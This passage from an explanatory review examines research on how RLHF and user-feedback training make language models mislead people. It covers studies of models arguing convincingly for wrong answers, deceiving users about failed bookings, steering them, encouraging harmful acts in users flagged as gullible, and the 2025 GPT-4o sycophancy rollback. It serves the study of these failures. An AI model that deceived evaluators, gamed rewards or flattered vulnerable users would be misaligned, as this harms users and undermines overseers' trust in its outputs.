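In the reading task, the control model had no incentive to write good arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. So PPO doesn't always make a model misleading, and the faults in the original training rewards matter. But the control replaced those rewards with an answer key, which no developer has on a hard task, so it can't show whether a reward model with better information would have prevented the problem.

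### Unintended sophistry and the failed detector

The paper matters partly because it claims to have studied U-Sophistry rather than the intended kind, "I-Sophistry". Wen and colleagues sort earlier experiments on I-Sophistry by what the researchers altered. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) altered the training data to teach a "sleeper agent" to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. Denison and colleagues altered the reward, and Sharma and colleagues prompted the model to deceive in their human study.

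Findings about artificial cases may not carry over to natural ones. To test this, Wen and colleagues tried a detector that works very well on sleeper agents, a probe like the one Papadatos and Freedman used to detect sycophancy. Its developers recorded the model's internal activity during two short exchanges that ask whether it is a helpful AI, with the model answering yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far the model's activity lies along that direction.

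This method had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad output higher than a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers strengthened the method by training a small neural network as the classifier and searching over its settings and the layer it read. They reported the best result they found on their own trained model, and it was still little better than guessing.

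Wen and colleagues conclude that success on deliberately built cases doesn't reliably predict success on natural ones. This seems right, though the probe could have failed for several reasons. A sleeper agent has two modes, and a probe can succeed by detecting which mode the model is in, but the RLHF model doesn't switch between modes in this way. It may also have no internal representation that an answer is wrong, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect.

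Later work has also weakened the case for deception probes in general. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes on honest text that looked deceptive, including sarcasm, games in which the user had asked for wrong answers, a medieval peasant's view of the world, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often labelled this text deceptive. A high score on a standard test may therefore come partly from the tone or setting of the text, which would help explain why a probe that works on one kind of model fails on another.

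### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI judges. They reran the reading task with the general reward and got the same pattern in the automatic measures. The training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

But Chandna and colleagues noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so its answers depended little on the question. The starting model released with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases. They went through the code to find out why and found two problems with the information the models received.

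The policy saw only the beginning of each story because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens was too short for the longest stories, but it allowed far more text than the code kept. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged the information insufficient in 88.6% of training cases and 86.4% of validation cases. These figures depend on an AI judge, but GPT-4o chose the correct answer 95% and 92% of the time when it had the full story.

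Neither reward model received the story during policy training. Each received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, so it could reward an argument that sounded right but could not check a quotation. The developers had also trained the task-specific reward model without the stories, while the general one had learned from ordinary chat comparisons. Without the story, even an excellent reward model could not have reliably rewarded correct answers.

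Together these problems nearly guaranteed that accuracy would stay flat. Suppose the shortened story settles 12% of the questions and the policy has to guess the rest. Even a perfectly honest policy would then score

$$0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

The starting model already scored about 52%. Unless the wording of the options gave clues, the policy could gain at most a few points by being right more often, and the reward model couldn't have detected the improvement. The policy could, however, gain a lot by arguing better for whichever option it chose.

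The critics write that the paper doesn't mention these features, but this is less clear-cut than they suggest. An appendix table omits the story from the inputs it lists for the task-specific reward model. However, it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers couldn't have learned from the table what each model received. The paper doesn't mention the shortening.

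The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in roughly 30–35% of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, and some reference solutions were longer. If a policy loses reward when its program exceeds the limit, training favors denser code, which could explain part of the fall in readability. Chandna and colleagues did not test this, and in the first version of their post they said they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the programming effect.

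### The repaired experiment

To see whether the missing information mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and made the policy give its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original policy had answered first and argued afterwards.

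With these changes, the training reward and true accuracy rose together. Accuracy reached at least 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. The size of the improvement is unclear because the critics report a rise from 49% to 72% in one passage and from 36% to 70% in another, without explaining the difference. Choosing between two options at random would give 50%, so the 36% may reflect incomplete answers being counted as wrong.

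The critics had changed several things at once, so they ran an ablation, a further experiment to isolate the effect of the missing text. They kept the new model and the new prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Model and answer format | Access to the story | True accuracy | Reward hacking, as the critics define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Policy sees the opening, reward model sees nothing | About 52% → about 50% | Yes |
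| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Policy sees the opening, reward model sees nothing | Little better than chance | No |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Both see the full story | Rises to 70–72% | No |
| Llama 2, answer first | Both see the full story | Not tested | Not tested |

In the two Llama 3.1 runs, access to the story made a large difference to accuracy. More surprisingly, the two runs with shortened stories show that reward hacking had already disappeared before the critics restored the missing text, so the change of model or prompts must have removed it. The critics didn't test these two changes separately, partly because each run with long stories occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

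They write that the reward hacking in the simulation was "entirely due to" the missing information, but their ablation shows that missing information was not enough to cause it. It may still have been necessary, but showing that would require running the untested combination in the last row, perhaps with stories short enough for Llama 2 to read in full.

The ablation result also depends on Chandna and colleagues' narrow definition of reward hacking, which requires the training reward to rise and true accuracy to fall. In the ablation, the reward apparently rose while accuracy stayed close to chance, which is still reward hacking in the everyday sense. Accuracy in the original run fell by only about two points, so the two runs may be more alike than the "yes" and "no" in the table suggest.

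The critics did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a run without reward hacking shouldn't mislead anyone. That is reasonable for the fully repaired run, where accuracy rose a lot, but less convincing for the ablation, because a model could keep the same accuracy while writing better arguments for its wrong answers. Only human evaluators could reveal that.

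They also left out the task-specific reward, because they saw no reason it would avoid the same problems, and they did not retrain the programming model. Their experiments therefore cover only the automatic measurements for one of the three setups.

### The original researchers' reply

The first version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, included a reply from the original researchers. The later version in the ICLR blog track does not include the reply.

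The reply first addresses whether the result was intentional. The researchers wanted to study what happens when supervision is flawed, so they regard the flaws in their reward models as part of the design. They never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. In their view, using an exploitable reward doesn't make the result intentional, because human preference models and automatic scores such as ROUGE can be exploited too. They also say that intention is a matter of degree.

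They answer the objection about shortened text by saying that popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used, commonly cuts long inputs. They accept that the leading laboratories can probably afford to train on long texts, but say that many other companies can't.

They argue that hiding the story from the task-specific reward model is realistic because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They also note that earlier studies of debate on QuALITY kept the full story from the judge.

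The first argument is hard to reconcile with how the paper presented its work. The reply calls the work a "model organism", a term for a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. But the paper describes "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts its approach with experiments that use unusual engineering, so a reader would naturally take the results as a sign of what ordinary training does. If the flaws were part of the design, the paper should have described them, especially the shortening.

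The critics go too far when they suggest that the study might belong under I-Sophistry. The paper defines that category by whether someone deliberately guided the model towards the behaviour, and a bug is not deliberate guidance. The better objection is that an unintended result can still come from an unusual setup, in which case it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

The argument about common software is also only partly persuasive. Inputs do get cut by accident, and a company might not notice. But a developer who read a few dozen outputs would probably see that the model always answered B and realize, even without an answer key, that something had gone wrong.

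### A bug, or the normal condition of hard tasks

The critics consider it a serious bug that the reward model had no access to the story, because developers want a reward model to have the information it needs. The original researchers think this limitation fairly represents supervision on difficult work.

The second view has a lot in its favour. Someone who rates a model's summary of three hundred company reports hasn't read the reports, and a reward model that is given only the prompt and the answer can't look anything up. In such cases the reward can only favour an answer for sounding right. Wen and colleagues set up an extreme case of this, and wrong answers became more convincing.

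But this defence applies only to the reward model. On a typical hard task, the policy has more information than the rater. In the lease example, the model had all forty pages and the rater had three minutes. The debate studies gave the full story to the debaters but not the judge. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy had a tenth of the story, and the people who later judged its answers had the whole text. In most cases the policy had no way to find the answer, so it wasn't hiding one. Training taught it to argue for a guess.

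When a policy can work out the truth, it can often argue more convincingly for a correct answer because real evidence is easier to find. Even a poorly informed reward model may therefore favour correct answers to some extent. Shortening the stories removed most of that advantage, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much training would push a well-informed policy towards persuasion alone.

The ablation counts against the second view in another way. If a reward model without access to the truth were enough to produce reward hacking, the effect should have appeared in the ablation too, where the reward model also had no access to the story, but by the critics' measure it didn't. The effect therefore seems to depend on details such as the base model or whether the model reasons before it answers, which would mean it isn't a general law about hard tasks.

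One detail of the critics' setup weakens this point. In their published prompts, they tell the policy that an outside checker will mark each quotation as genuine or not, and they tell the reward model not to trust unmarked ones. If this checker was running during the ablation, the reward model could detect invented quotations without seeing the story. Invented evidence was one of the main tactics in the original experiment. Reward hacking may then have disappeared because of a simple form of fact-checking, and we would learn less from the result about what happens when the reward model has no access to the truth.

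The critique weakens the explanation for the human results more than the results themselves. Evaluators with the full passage, a financial incentive and some training accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often after the model was trained with RLHF, and the code review does not change that measurement. The result also shows that tricks that work on a reward model can work on people who have more information than the reward model did, which theory had left open.

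The critique weakens the programming result somewhat less than the reading result, because about two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. The programming result's main weakness is its hand-built reward for passing two simple tests. Programs that fail the other tests can obviously still earn that reward, and ordinary RLHF doesn't use one like it. However, developers do train coding models on automatic tests, and incomplete tests could create the same incentive.

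None of these results measures how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead evaluators. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' ratings with a properly working system. The repaired run gives some reason for optimism, because the policy mostly learned to answer correctly when both it and the reward model could read the story. However, QuALITY questions are easy for anyone who has read the story, so that run no longer tests a task that is hard to supervise.

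### Related evidence and tests that could settle the dispute

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on its Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. This is evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together in a setup without the QuALITY bugs, but it is weaker evidence that people end up with false beliefs, because counting misleading phrases doesn't measure what readers conclude.

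Gupta and colleagues, who include Fluri, one of the critics, distinguish evidence of what a model does, evidence of its effects and evidence of the cause, which helps separate the claims in this dispute. A claim that a model misleads people is about effects and normally requires a study with people. A claim about why it misleads them requires researchers to vary the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. Wen and colleagues have strong evidence of an effect on people, and their control shows that the reward contributed to it. They didn't vary the information that the models received, so they couldn't tell whether the effect came from a general weakness of human feedback or from missing text.

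The missing experiment would combine the two studies by giving a policy the full story, training it against a reward model that lacks the story, and asking people to judge the outputs under a time limit. This would reproduce the usual situation on hard tasks, where the model has more information than its rater. Running the same policy with and without a quotation checker would show whether the checker explains the critics' ablation result.

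A smaller test wouldn't need any new training, because the trained programming model can be downloaded from Wen's 2024 model page, *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Other researchers could show the model's programs to more than ten evaluators, restrict the comparison to problems whose descriptions fit within 384 tokens, and give some evaluators an hour instead of ten minutes.

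## Training on feedback from users

The people who judged stories and programs for Wen and colleagues had no personal interest in the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to her sister usually has a personal interest in the reply, and she can give it a thumbs up as soon as she has read it. A bad answer can therefore win a user's approval more easily than an annotator's. Developers like user ratings because they cost nothing to collect and because users tend to stay with a model that pleases them.

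### Why users are easier to game than annotators

Users often want a particular answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters favour agreement more strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* allows a rough check of this. It covers votes by real users on Chatbot Arena and choices by crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, who had to choose as if they had written the requests. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the rater preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which the rater preferred the less agreeable one.

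| | Chatbot Arena (users) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 |

Overall, users favoured agreement no more than crowdworkers did, but they favoured it much more when the stakes were high, and when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, where a good adviser would disagree. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims (−2.3). The datasets also differ in their conversations and in the models that wrote the answers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the raters.

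Users also rate responses before they know the outcome. A traveller may give a thumbs up when an assistant says her flight is booked, then find out at the airport that it isn't. She is unlikely to change the rating afterward. Annotators often judge just as quickly, but a developer can give them more time or a reference answer.

A model also usually knows more about a user than about an annotator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. A user reveals her opinions and worries in the conversation, and the product may store notes about her from earlier ones. The model can then flatter her and be frank with someone else. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as some did for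 HH-RLHF, reveal similar information.

Suppose 2% of users would rate a reply one point higher if it encouraged them to keep gambling, and the other 98% would rate it one point lower. Encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96 points, so a model that can't tell users apart learns to discourage gambling. Encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.02 points. The gain is small, but it stays positive as long as there are any susceptible users.

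The model also has to recognise susceptible users. With these ratings, encouragement raises a group's average rating only if more than half of the group is susceptible. Of 10,000 users, 200 are susceptible. If a cue appears in 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, the group with the cue contains 180 susceptible users and 98 others, so encouragement raises its average rating. If the cue appears in 5% of everyone else, the group contains 490 others, and encouragement no longer raises the average. The rarity of susceptible users therefore offers some protection, but only when the cues are vague.

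### Training on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to game users, using other language models to play the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users normally rate one answer rather than compare two.

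In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with the new model until the ratings stopped rising. They did not ask the simulated users for a thumbs up or down directly, because the language models playing them were bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

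Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four environments:

| Environment | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish and leave out its dangers |
| Booking-assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
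| Action-advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | To nudge hesitant users into trying it |
| Political-questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, except for some in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

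Booking-assistance is a small version of the hidden-action problem that Lang and colleagues analysed, because the user never sees the tool's error message. The user also didn't have to be unusually gullible to give the ratings she did, since anyone who wants a ticket will probably prefer to hear that she has one unless she can check.

KTO explores little because it can only reinforce replies that the current model produces, but it still undid much of the model's safety training. The researchers found similar results with another simple training method and with three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations lead to worse manipulation.

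### How the model singled out susceptible users

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy-talk, because many people would value a hard truth about their drinking. They therefore split the therapy-talk users into two groups. Gameable users wanted the chatbot to support their harmful wish, and the chatbot's notes described them as gullible or overdependent on its advice. The notes described the other users as independent and able to make their own decisions.

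When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group became smaller. This may be partly because the training used only the top 6.25% of conversations as thumbs-up examples. If these were selected from all users together and the gameable 2% gave the highest ratings, that group's conversations could make up about a third of the examples.

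The researchers confirmed that the character notes triggered the behaviour. When a user asked about methamphetamine and the prompt had no character notes, the trained model advised against it. When they added two lines describing the user as overdependent and inclined to take the chatbot's word as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

A company checking this model could easily miss the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. These tests rarely contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but ordinary training on feedback produced this behaviour.

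The word "gullible" gives the model a strong hint, so the researchers also tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users:

- With no notes and only subtle differences in the opening message, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one turn but managed easily with two.
- With identical openings, it could learn who was gameable only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
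- With a favourite colour as the only difference, it learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue.

These variations show that the model doesn't need to read a description of a weakness, but not that it could find a subtle cue when only 2% of users are gameable. The gambling example suggests that this is much harder. In that experiment, the notes separated the groups almost perfectly because the researchers wrote them to match how each user would rate the replies.

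The favourite-colour result is also relevant to whether the model manipulates users on purpose, because liking red doesn't make anyone easier to persuade. The model adjusts its answers to the people who will reward them, as a manipulator would, but it can do this just by learning to associate a cue with reward. It doesn't need to understand why some users are susceptible.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by asking a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in rare cases it wrote about exploiting the user's vulnerability. In one test, 19 of 20 responses recommended methamphetamine even though the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, comparing it to how people find arguments for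 what they already want to do. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety training to every round, using examples from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, two public sets of human preferences. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

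The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini examine each conversation and exclude harmful ones from training, whatever rating the user had given. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of written principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, excluding anything above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with the rejected conversations used as thumbs-down examples.

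Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and using the harm score and the thumbs-down examples together did not combine their benefits. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

The filter backfired in the booking-assistance task. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. It might ask a user whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather, when its only reason for asking was that the booking tool had failed. This is harder for users to detect than a false confirmation, which they discover when they turn up without a ticket, because a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that anything went wrong.

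Suppose that users rate an honest report of the error 3, a reply that talks them out of the trip 6, and a false confirmation 9. Without a filter, training favours the false confirmation. If a filter removes only the false confirmation, training favours talking the user out of the trip, which is now the highest-rated reply left. Training would favour the honest report only if the filter removed every dishonest reply that users rate above 3.

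GPT-4o-mini, the model used as the filter, had trouble recognising the subtler steering even though it had the information it needed. Its input included the tool's error, and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding errors was a form of deception. A more capable judge would probably catch more of the steering, but any tactic it missed would have the same advantage.

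### How realistic the simulated users are

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the ratings. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the language model playing a gameable user that the user wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, so it is not surprising that a model trained on those ratings learned to approve. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and had users in the action-advice conversations enjoy their first experience of something harmful.

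Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that their conclusions require only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, which is why the 2% result matters to them. Users could do so because they want validation, can't yet see the consequences, don't know what the chatbot did, or want to make it behave badly.

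This reply is convincing that such users exist, since some people surely give a thumbs up to encouragement that they will later regret. But a model can only target these users if it can recognise them, and the experiment made that easy. Real users leave much noisier clues, most never rate an answer, and nobody knows whether the most susceptible ones rate more often than others. A company would also normally combine their ratings with other rewards, and these might outweigh the ratings.

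The researchers did not use real people because repeated rounds of deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, arguing that paid evaluators should be harder to game than users, but the faults in that study's code weaken this evidence.

The experiment's most informative results are those that the simulated ratings did not guarantee. The model's earlier safety training quickly failed, the model gave harmful advice only to the people who rewarded it, and neither standard tests nor filtering reliably dealt with the problem. A company that trains on real feedback could face the same difficulties even if gameable users are much rarer or harder to identify than in the simulation.

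### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

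OpenAI explained the April update briefly on 29 April and at greater length on 2 May. The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company wanted to improve the model's default personality and put too much weight on short-term feedback. The second describes the changes in training. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added more recent data.

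Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy can increase this way even if the primary signal has no fault. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction still leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

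Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of prompts, and these offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the existing one, and the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

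Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the disagreement. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had added a reward for better thumbs ratings. If users liked flattery, a more flattering model would do better on both the reward and the test. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts were more informative than the favourable ratings, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

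By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behavioural problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new models early. It said it would change how it collects and uses feedback in training to favour long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

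OpenAI also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, which might work against the other measures. In tests of 14 models, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

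The incident is stronger evidence than the simulations that training on real users' ratings can make a widely used model worse. It is unclear how much of the change came from those ratings, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's accounts also give no sign that the model had learned to target susceptible users. It seems to have flattered people generally, which may be why they noticed within days.

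### How flattery affects the people who receive it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done and how such approval affects people. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests ran from March to August 2025, and the models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o was also tested, but in a version from November 2024, so the results do not reflect the update that OpenAI withdrew.

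The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since it is close to the average of the results on three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' rate of approval was 48 points above the human rate of 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen posts where the community blamed the poster, so the human rate was 0%.
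- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as deception or forgery, the models approved 47% of the time.

The Reddit result does not clearly show that the models favoured the user. They had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared about half of the posters, and a model could score 51% through poor moral judgement alone. The ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yang and colleagues used on open models, includes a better test. It presents the same dispute from each side and counts how often a model clears both people.

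The other two rates cover only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues excluded the rest because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. They report the same pattern when they include those answers, but the two rates don't measure the share of all replies that flatter the user.

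The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed them, and read one AI-written reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the difference between participants who received approval and those who received disapproval.

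| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Willingness to repair included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person less often.

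A warm tone did not change how much the replies affected people's judgement of the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Making a chatbot sound less friendly, or reminding users that it is a machine, would probably not solve the problem.

Participants preferred the approving replies even though these made them less willing to make amends. They rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In both the live chat and the experiment that varied tone, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many described the approving chatbot as fair or objective. A user who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has little reason to give it a thumbs down.

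The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The live chat used one version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another instructed to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore come from people feeling guilty after a chatbot condemned them. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. But an adviser who sympathised with the user and also explained the other person's side would have been a fairer comparison, and users might have liked that adviser as much as the flattering one.

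The live chat is also weaker evidence than the imagined disputes that approval led people to the wrong conclusion. A crowd had already judged the person in the imagined disputes to be at fault, but the researchers asked live chat participants for ambiguous conflicts, and some of those participants may have been in the right. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone later apologised or kept using the chatbot.

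### The incentive and the cause

These experiments are direct evidence of an incentive to flatter. People rated a model higher and were more inclined to return to it when it approved of their behaviour. Companies measure both and can train on them. A developer who rewarded high ratings would therefore also reward unwarranted approval, at least when the alternative is blunt disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it increases engagement. The GPT-4o incident is partial evidence against this, since OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well with users in testing. Obvious flattery can embarrass a company, so the incentive probably favours flattery that users don't recognise.

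The experiments provide much less evidence about why the 11 models approve of users so often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't train any models. Their experiments with people used approval that GPT-4o produced by default or that they requested through instructions. Their survey of 11 finished models can't separate the effect of user ratings from that of pretraining, example answers or annotators' preferences.

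The open models that Yang and colleagues examined suggest another source. Most of their sycophancy was present before preference training, and that includes social sycophancy, such as validating users or accepting their framing of a problem:

| Model | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
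| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The comparison with the pretrained models is rough because those models needed a different prompt and often gave incoherent answers, which the researchers excluded. The scores also don't show what training on thumbs ratings would have added.

To test whether the reward from user ratings makes a model endorse bad decisions more often, a company could train the same model with and without that reward and compare the two versions. OpenAI may already have part of this evidence, because it tested the changes in the April update separately before combining them, but it did not include those results in either of its accounts of the update. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested had commented directly on the study.

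## Rubrics and AI judges in place of human raters

Developers who want to depend less on the approval of annotators and users can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have an AI model check answers against it. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, but language models write many others because a training run may need a separate rubric for each of more than ten thousand prompts.

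An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $y$ as meeting criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Some rubrics also deduct points for things an answer should avoid. One advantage over a reward model is that developers can see which criteria earned an answer its points.

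### A summary that meets every criterion

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a trial that tested a sleep app on 400 adults with insomnia. Half received the app, and 120 of those 200 stopped using it. The 80 who finished the programme slept 40 minutes longer a night, but all 200 together slept no better than the people without the app.

| Criterion | Weight | Text that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| States the research question | 1 | "Researchers tested whether an app can help adults with insomnia." |
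| Gives the number of participants | 1 | "They enrolled 400 people." |
| Reports a main finding with a figure | 3 | "People who completed the programme slept 40 minutes longer a night." |
| Names at least one limitation | 2 | "All participants lived in one country." |
| Explains what the finding means for doctors | 2 | "Doctors could suggest the app before prescribing pills." |
| Uses plain language | 1 | (The whole summary) |

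A careful judge would give this summary ten points out of ten, but a reader would conclude from it that the app works, and the trial does not provide good evidence of that. A summary that reported the result for the whole group would also score ten, so the reward does not favor it over this one.

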